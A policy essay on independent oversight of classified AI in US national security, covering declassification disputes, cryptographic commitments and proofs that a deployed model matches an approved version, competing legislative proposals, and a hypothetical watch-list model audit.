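Congress could create a stronger incentive to publish by forbidding an agency to renew a system's approval while a public finding about it is overdue. The FISC's certification runs until March 2027, according to EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). If such a rule applied to the FISC, the government would have to publish the 2026 ruling before getting another year of surveillance. Allowing a single 30-day extension would prevent a dispute over redactions from immediately shutting down a useful system.

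### Who should settle disputes over redactions

People who ask an agency to declassify a document can appeal to a government panel, but its members come from executive agencies. Under the National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review Appeals*, a requester normally has to appeal within the agency first. If the agency never answers the original request, the requester must wait 365 days before the panel will consider it. The declassification board has little power, since its role is advisory under the text of the law on GovInfo.

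Congress can release secrets itself. Under Senate rules, the Intelligence Committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. This gives senators a way around an unreasonable refusal, but they may choose what to release for political advantage. FPRI's *Why So Secret?* (2018) argues that the House Intelligence Committee's competing partisan releases about the Carter Page wiretaps only politicised the process.

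A judge would be a better arbiter for routine disputes. A cleared declassification specialist from outside the agency could help the judge, who would apply the same test of damage that officials must use when they classify a document. The agency could appeal once, quickly, to a higher court.

The president might argue that the Constitution gives him control over national security secrets, and *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) offers some support for this. But judges can already order agencies to release records under FOIA, so giving this power to a judicial arbiter would depart less from current law than giving it to a new board. The arbiter would still need firm instructions to test the government's reasons for secrecy, because judges in FOIA cases tend to defer to agencies on national security.

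### Whether totals help an adversary

The usual objection to such disclosures is that an adversary can learn from small pieces of information. FPRI's article connects the FISC's secrecy with the "unique fragility" of communications intelligence. Someone who discovers that a phone is tapped can stop using it, and the source is lost.

Totals can cause the same harm when they cover very little. If an agency reports one AI system for monitoring a small country's navy in June and two in July, that navy may guess that something it did in July attracted attention. Readers can also work out an unpublished figure by subtracting one total from another. If one table lists 60 systems for all agencies and another lists 54 for all except the Coast Guard, the Coast Guard must have six.

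These risks are a much better reason to publish carefully than to publish nothing. The overseer can publish figures once a year, some months after the year ends, in broad, fixed categories. It can merge any category with fewer than five systems into another and give Congress the exact number. It should also check that readers can't work out a withheld number by subtracting figures in old and new tables.

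For each figure, the overseer should ask what an adversary could do differently after reading it. An army that learns a model misses a third of trucks under netting will know to buy netting, but it cannot act on the fact that four of 60 systems made more errors than their approvals allowed. Intelligence agencies already publish an unrounded count of Section 702 targets, and no target can tell from it whether he is included.

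An adversary might take comfort from learning that the Pentagon had suspended a third of its AI systems, even without knowing which ones. The overseer could delay publishing that figure until the suspensions ended. It should still disclose the delay, because otherwise the public would hear least about the worst years.

### Proving things about secret records

All of these rules require the public to trust whoever compiles the figures, but cryptography can reduce the trust needed. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park proposed using it to show that officials' recorded actions were consistent with secret law. A year later, in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) built and measured a prototype for ordinary criminal investigations, where judges approve secret orders for people's emails and other data.

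Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had found that judges often forgot to unseal orders when the need for secrecy ended. He proposed attaching a public cover sheet to every secret order. Frankle and colleagues started from his proposal and replaced the cover sheet with four cryptographic tools.

A commitment lets a judge keep a document secret and later prove that it has not been changed. A computer combines the document with a long random number and turns them into a short string of characters, which reveals nothing useful about the document. If the judge later publishes the document and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the string matches.

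Judges post their commitments to a dated public ledger that nobody can edit. Each entry also includes the date when secrecy should end, so outsiders can see which orders are overdue for release.

**Secure joint computation** lets judges add up their figures without showing them to each other. For example, one judge has issued seven orders and another four. The first splits 7 into 52, −81 and 36, and sends one piece to each of three servers. The second does the same with 4, splitting it into 10, 25 and −31. Each server adds its two pieces, and the results, 62, −56 and 5, sum to 11. No server receives either judge's number. A real system uses a form of arithmetic in which each piece looks completely random. The prototype had twelve servers, one for each regional court of appeals, and kept the judges' figures secret as long as at least one server remained honest.

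**Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. An agency can prove that the email address in its request to a company is the one the judge approved, while keeping the address secret. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the address matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

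In an investigation, the judge would post a commitment to the order on the ledger. The agency would post a commitment to its request, with a proof that the request matches the order. The company would then post a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered. If the agency asks for an account the order does not cover, it cannot produce a valid proof, and anyone reading the ledger can see that the proof is missing or invalid.

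The computing demands were modest even in 2018. The twelve servers could add up figures from 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds. Answering questions such as "how many judges issued more than ten orders?" took much longer, up to tens of minutes in the larger tests. A proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create and occupied 287 bytes, less than a short email. Checking it took a third of a second at most. These results came from laboratory tests using random data on a single computer. Smith called the system a "proof of concept" in an article by MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where the team worked.

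Two features need care in national security work. The first is the secret random data used to set up the proofs, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, ideally from different branches of government, create this data together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its part. The second is that ledger entries are permanent, so a future advance in code-breaking could expose old secrets. Some commitments hide their contents even from an adversary with unlimited computing power, but such an adversary could forge a different document to fit the commitment. The overseer therefore also needs to keep the originals safe.

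Even the simplest of these tools would have helped with the March 2026 ruling. On the day it ruled, the court could have posted a separate commitment for each paragraph, along with a release date. Outsiders would then have known when the ruling became overdue. Once the government published it, they could have checked that the visible paragraphs were unaltered and counted the missing ones. But a ledger would not have forced anyone to release the ruling.

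### A fingerprint for an approved model

An overseer of classified AI could start with commitments alone. For example, after it approves a version of the language model that summarises intercepted messages, its inspectors would collect the weights, instructions, tool settings and safeguards into one package. A standard program would then reduce the package to a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one character of the instructions would produce a completely different fingerprint.

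The inspectors should combine that fingerprint with a secret random number and publish the resulting commitment instead of the fingerprint itself. If they published the fingerprint and the agency used a model that anyone can download, a foreign intelligence service could calculate the fingerprints of all the popular models and look for a match. The inspectors can use the commitments to build a public record like this one.

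| Date | Public entry | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Commitment A, approved for one year | The overseer has approved a version of some system |
| 10 June | The running version matches A | The agency is still using the approved version |
| 2 September | The running version does not match A | The agency changed something after 10 June |
| 20 September | Commitment B, approved for one year | The overseer has now approved a new version |

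Outsiders learn that the agency may have run an unapproved version for up to 84 days before the September inspection, but not what the system does or which company supplied it. If someone later sues over a wrong summary, the overseer can show a judge the original package and the random number. The judge can then confirm that the package is the version the overseer tested, without relying on the overseer's word.

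A mismatch does not prove misconduct, because a harmless repair changes the fingerprint just as a new model does. The inspectors would have to examine the change and publish whether it needed a new review. An adversary might also learn from the dates how often an agency updates its models. Frankle and colleagues discuss letting judges post entries without revealing which court they belong to, and an AI overseer could similarly post all agencies' entries together once a month.

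### Proving which model produced an answer

A fingerprint shows which version of the model was on the server when the inspector looked, but the agency could have used another version the night before. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer.

Full zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest guarantee but have been far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. Each step produces about one word or part of a word, so proving a 2,000-step answer would take more than 18 days.

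Newer methods are faster, mostly because they prove less or divide the work.

- *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can work at once, and checks the result against a published commitment to the weights. Its proofs take about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, a figure that covers only models much smaller than current ones.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a cheaper method with zkLLM on a model with seven billion parameters. Where zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the calculation, the new method needed about six milliseconds to commit to it and far less than that to open one part for checking. But its proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the model's weights, which would be a problem for a secret model.
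- *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, reports 15.7 seconds of proving for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a test passage of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The larger model had 104 times as many parameters but took only 8.3 times as long.

These times come from different tasks, so they cannot be ranked against each other, but they suggest that occasional proofs for medium-sized models are becoming practical. An agency that summarises a million messages a day could not spend two minutes proving each summary, but it could prove a random sample that the overseer chose afterwards.

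An overseer with a security clearance can often use a simpler check. It keeps its own copy of the approved model and reruns a random sample of logged prompts. Two runs of the same model may differ slightly because different chips round differently, and *DiFR* addresses how to tell such differences from a change of model. If the logged answers differ from the overseer's by more than rounding could explain, the agency probably did not use the approved model. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for convincing people who cannot see the model, such as the public, a foreign ally or a court without clearance.

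Similar methods can cover training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) demonstrates a proof that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset. With an eight-billion-parameter model and a set of medical questions, creating the proof took under a second. An intelligence agency might use such a proof to show that its model learned only from files the overseer had approved, but the proof would not show that the agency had collected those files lawfully.

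### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof shows that records are consistent with each other or with a rule, but the records may be false. For example, an agency might have to prove that an analyst opened the original message before acting on each summary. If the software marks a message as opened whenever the analyst clicks past a warning, the agency can produce a valid proof even if the analyst never read the message.

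Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot ensure that the ledger matches real events. Their design relies partly on the participants watching each other. If an agency posts one request and sends the company another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. If the two collude, they can post nothing, or post false entries that are consistent with each other. The prototype's only remaining protection is a later trial, at which a judge could ask for the ledger entries.

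Classified AI would have even less of this protection. The agency often runs the model on its own network, where the supplier cannot see the prompts, and few intelligence cases reach trial. The overseer's inspectors would have to take the company's place by comparing the ledger with server records, visiting without warning and interviewing analysts. They would also have to look for models that the agency never registered, which would not appear in the ledger.

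If the filters in the March 2026 ruling really let analysts search for Americans' messages without creating a record, a ledger of recorded searches would have looked complete despite missing those searches, and every proof about it could still have been valid. An agency should therefore make its systems record every use, and let inspectors test whether they do, before it spends money on proofs.

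## Proposals for a dedicated overseer, tested on one case

No American overseer can make every national security agency log its use of AI and let inspectors test the logs. Some published proposals would create a body to do part of that job. Others would strengthen the existing overseers or have agencies check themselves and report to Congress.

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written under President Biden, proposes an AI authority modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Ashley Deeks, who described the double black box, would mostly strengthen existing checks. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, recommends moving privacy oversight into Congress. In the Senate, Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would regulate the Pentagon's riskiest uses of AI,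 and Adam Schiff's *S. 4402* (2026) covers AI that can read FISA data before anyone has removed information about Americans.

| Proposal | Who appoints or decides | What they may see | What they may order | Staff | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority | The president, with Senate approval, as at the PCLOB | Classified files, training data, test results and models | Nothing, but they may recommend ending a use | Full-time members and technical staff; number unstated | Reports, with a duty to seek their declassification |
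| Stronger existing checks | The president approves high-risk uses; Congress forms a joint committee | What the executive reports | Congress can pass laws or withhold money | Permanent committee staff | The executive's explanations of its policies |
| Office in Congress | Congress, perhaps through the GAO | Live system logs, except classified ones | Nothing, but they may give legal opinions | Unstated | Unstated |
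| Gillibrand's bill | A senior Pentagon official chosen by the defence secretary | Tests, legal reviews and usage records | They may refuse deployment | No new office | Nothing; Congress gets notices |
| S. 4402 | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence report to Congress and the FISA courts | A description of each system, its tests and its training data | Nothing | No new office | The unclassified version of one report |

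### A new board or a repaired PCLOB

The AI authority would oversee all AI in national security systems, while the PCLOB's remit might exclude some of it, such as AI in counterintelligence programmes that target Chinese Americans. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist. It had issued eight public reports and four follow-up assessments in total.

Under the Just Security plan, each agency head would name a senior official to tell the authority about every existing or proposed AI system. All the authority's members would work full-time. Part-time service may be one reason only one PCLOB member had ever served a full six years. But the plan doesn't protect members from dismissal, so a president could remove them as easily as Trump removed members of the PCLOB.

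The idea of a broader PCLOB predates modern AI. The ACLU's *Enforcing Privacy* (2009) asked Congress to give the board, which then had no members, oversight of all government agencies. More recent proposals focus on independence. Laperruque (2025) urged Congress to ensure the board could be strong and independent. Judith Starr (2026), in *Guardrails for Democracy*, argues that Congress must protect citizens in case it later surrenders power to the president. She would build on laws passed after Richard Nixon's abuses, such as the Privacy Act of 1974, but accepts that this depends on voters electing a willing Congress. Since *Slaughter*, even a willing Congress may be unable to protect the members of a board that stays in the executive branch.

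### Stronger checks and an office in Congress

Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework law for high-risk AI, modelled on the law for covert action. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports her suggestion that the president be required to approve high-risk uses. Deeks thinks politicians can agree on procedures more easily than on which uses to ban. She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI and an expert board to supplement existing checks, which could resemble the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

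In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel points out that notices to Congress suit separate events, whereas a battlefield AI system may run continuously. Congress would have to define which decisions or failures require a notice, and its members may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. Patel also doubts that the FISC would ask for a model's training data and error rates unless Congress required the government to supply them. A president's signature would make it harder to blame a subordinate afterwards, but no president could study every update.

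Trahan's staff wrote their report in February 2026, when they expected the Supreme Court to end the independence of executive branch overseers. They propose that agencies automatically send logs of high-risk data processing to a repository in Congress. Investigators could also get read-only accounts on agency systems and work inside an agency during an inquiry. This would be much faster than requesting documents and waiting weeks for them. But the plan concerns personal data in general, and the staff say agencies could "trivially" filter out classified logs before sending them. An overseer of classified AI needs those logs, so Congress would have to build a secret repository or send inspectors to read them at the agency.

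### The bills of 2026

Under Gillibrand's bill, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested a "high-consequence" system realistically, kept adequate logs and prepared a fallback. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a new category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. AI companies would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen model weights, and seven days to report dangerous model behaviour. The bill does not require anyone to send these reports to an inspector general.

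In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González asked why anyone would pass such a law when an enthusiast for military AI like Emil Michael could give the approval. He is right that this would not be independent review. The bill is much stricter on fully autonomous weapons. With some exceptions, mostly defensive, the Pentagon could field one only if Congress passed a resolution naming the system, and the permission would expire after three years.

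Other bills contain useful provisions. MeriTalk reports that Schiff's HALO Act would require a new review after any significant modification to the AI in a weapon, and would let staff report misuse anonymously. Senator Slotkin's bill would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). In the House, the *Protecting Americans from Unauthorized Surveillance Act* (2026) would create an office in the Justice Department to challenge weak FISA applications.

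The annual defence bill has a better chance of becoming law than any of these. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. Last year's act, already in force, gives a Pentagon team until January 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could leave out powerful systems with few users.

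### The case against a new body

A new overseer might duplicate existing work. Inspectors general can already examine AI systems, the Pentagon has its assessment team, and all of them would compete for the same few testers with security clearances. In Germany, the BND was able to cite a new overseer's role as a reason to refuse an older one. But internal testers depend on the department they test, and Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. Duplication is a good reason for overseers to share testers and test results, but not a good reason to leave every power of suspension with the agency.

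The Trump administration's main concern is delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon in January that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says agencies must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that troops depend on. A law giving an overseer the power to suspend systems would have to override that instruction.

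Delays in combat can lead to deaths. Responsible Statecraft reports that American forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, so waiting a week for each software fix would have been unworkable. This argument against delay is much weaker for a watch-list model, because an agency can usually keep running the old version while someone tests the new one.

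Oversight also creates a risk of leaks. Each overseer adds people who know secrets, and a central store of every agency's logs would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Inspecting models and logs on the agency's premises reduces this risk but makes inspections slower and more expensive.

A weak overseer could also be worse than none, because officials could call a system "independently reviewed" when nobody had tested it. Guariglia (2026) told a hearing in June that secrecy hides a model's mistakes. An overseer's approval might therefore be the only thing people hear about a system. A weak overseer can also damage trust in other bodies. Privacy Daily reports a warning that if Europeans thought the PCLOB would certify policies whenever the administration wanted, they would doubt the impartiality of other American privacy bodies. These risks are a reason not to create another purely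 advisory board unless it has to publish which systems it could not examine.

### A hypothetical watch-list model

This case is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. An intelligence agency within the Defence Department uses a classified model to rank 100,000 foreigners abroad each month for possible links to terrorism. The model processes raw FISA data and flags the highest-ranked people. Reviewers then decide whether to put them on a watch-list.

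The agency starts using the model on 1 January and updates it in March, June and October. The March update changes little. After the June update, the model confuses people whose names have similar English spellings. The October update happens to remove the fault.

| Each month | Before the June update | After the June update |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
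| False positives | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 25% |
| Review hours needed, at 30 minutes a flag | 500 | 600 |
| Review hours available | 500 | 500 |
| Flags nobody has time to review | 0 | 200 |

Reviewers reject 80% of the false positives they check. Before June, they miss 20 of the 100 each month, so 20 innocent people go on the list. After the update, they check 1,000 of the 1,200 flags. About 250 of those checked are false positives, and reviewers miss 50 of them. The agency lists the other 200 people unchecked to clear the backlog, and about 50 of them are innocent. Wrongful listings therefore rise fivefold to 100 a month, although false positives only triple. Over the four months to October, 400 innocent people go on the list instead of 80.

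An outside examiner could find the fault by checking 100 random flags a month. A healthy model would get about ten of them wrong, so the examiner would raise an alarm at 18 or more wrong flags. A healthy model would trigger this alarm in about 1% of months, while the faulty one would have about a 96% chance of triggering it in its first month. If each check takes three hours, the audit takes 300 hours, or a month's work for two people. Auditing 60 systems this closely would take 120 examiners, so an overseer could do it only for the riskiest ones.

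The sample must come from the people the model flagged. A random sample of 1,000 from everyone the model ranked would take ten times as long to check and would contain, on average, only one false positive before the update and three after it.

### How the designs would handle it

One design in the comparison splits oversight between an office of Congress, which tests systems, and a court, which can refuse or suspend them. The agency must submit every update for review, and the office audits 100 flags a month. The comparison also assumes that the defence secretary has labelled this kind of ranking high-consequence. Without that label, Gillibrand's bill would not cover the ranking, although it would generally ban using AI to put Americans inside the United States on a watch-list.

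| Stage | Who would notice | Who could act | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The AI authority; Congress, under Deeks's plan or either bill; the split design's office | The split design's court | At most, a higher total number of systems |
| Approval | The same bodies | The president under Deeks's plan; a Pentagon official under Gillibrand's bill; the court | Nothing about this model |
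| Challenge | An amicus before the court | The court | Nothing until the court's ruling comes out |
| June update | The split design's office; the AI authority, if it asks | The court | That the court approved a new version of some system |
| Incident | The agency's reviewers, then the split design's office | The agency or the court | Nothing yet |
| Dismissal of a board member | Everyone | Congress, by withholding money or confirmations | The dismissal, but not which inquiries it stopped |
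| Publication | The AI authority, if it investigated; the split design's office | Whoever controls declassification | A redacted report or a yearly count |

The table omits the office that Trahan's staff propose because the office's logs would exclude the model. The Pentagon's assessment team would probably skip the model too, since three or four full-time reviewers can do 500 hours of work a month and the model would have far fewer than 500 users.

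S. 4402 would require notice to the intelligence and judiciary committees, and to the presiding judges of the FISC and its appeals court, before the model first read raw FISA data. The FISC could then ask about the model when it next reviewed the agency's procedures. But the bill provides for a public version of only the initial report, not later notices, so the public might never learn of a system that came into use afterwards.

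Most of the proposals fail on the June update. S. 4402 does not mention updates, and Gillibrand's bill requires notice only for the first use of a category. Deeks's plan depends on whether the law treats an update as a new high-risk use. The AI authority could examine changes after deployment, but the agency would have to notify it only of systems, not of versions. The HALO Act's rule on modifications would be a good model if Congress extended it beyond weapons.

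Even under the split design, the faulty version could pass if the test cases contained few similar names. A technical amicus might ask for a test with more of them, which would be the easiest way to catch the fault. The people being ranked could also suggest such a test, but they don't know the model exists.

In June, the agency's reviewers would be the first to see a change. They would reject about 200 of every 1,000 flags they checked, up from 80. By the end of the first week, they would have rejected about 50 flags instead of 20. An overseer reading live logs could notice this almost at once. But the rejection rate isn't enough on its own, because it would fall again if tired reviewers began approving everything.

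Without live logs, the split design's two examiners would spend July checking flags from June, and the court could order the agency to restore the old version on 1 August. If it did, 240 innocent people would go on the list over the four months instead of 400. The court could also order reviewers to check the 400 people listed without review in June and July, 100 of whom would be innocent. At 30 minutes per person, this would take 200 hours and remove about 80 of the innocent people, leaving about 160 on the list in total. Under the two bills, neither the congressional committees nor the FISA judges would have a duty to look for the fault, and the supplier might not be able to see the flags. An inspector who tested only the current model in November would find it working normally.

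If the AI authority has three members in July and the president dismisses one, under the PCLOB's rules it could continue an existing inquiry into the model but not open a new one. A president could also replace the Pentagon official who approves systems under Gillibrand's bill. The split design's office and court would keep working, although a majority in Congress could cut the office's budget.

The following year, the AI authority might publish a redacted report, and the split design's office would state that one system had exceeded its error limit for two months. The agency could truthfully say that the model had wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the people it ranked, but the public would also need the 25% figure to understand how bad the fault was. Under any of the designs, nobody would tell the wrongly listed people what had happened to them.

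### Failures that no design would catch

An overseer cannot review a system it does not know about. To avoid review, the agency might call the model a search filter or move the ranking to a tool it registered for something else. The Justice Department claimed in early 2025 to have fixed the FBI's search-tool problem, but the FISC ruled in March 2026 that the problem was continuing, according to a document published by GovInfo. Surprise inspections and anonymous complaints would make it harder to hide a system, but could not guarantee that someone would find it.

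The examiners also rely on the agency's intelligence to decide which flags are correct. Suppose an informer's false report leads the model to flag 60 innocent people a month, and the examiners count them among the 900 correct flags. The true error rate before June is then 160 in 1,000, or 16%, but the examiners would still estimate it at about 10%. Better statistics would not help, because the model, the reviewers and the examiners all rely on the same false report.

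An audit of flags also cannot detect dangerous people the model missed. If 50 such people were among the 99,000 it did not flag, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 40% chance of including one. An overseer that counted only false positives might therefore push the agency towards a model that wrongly flagged fewer people but missed more attackers.

Some harm would also continue after a successful correction. A foreign government that had copied the watch-list in July could keep stopping innocent travellers for years, and an American court could not order it to delete their names.
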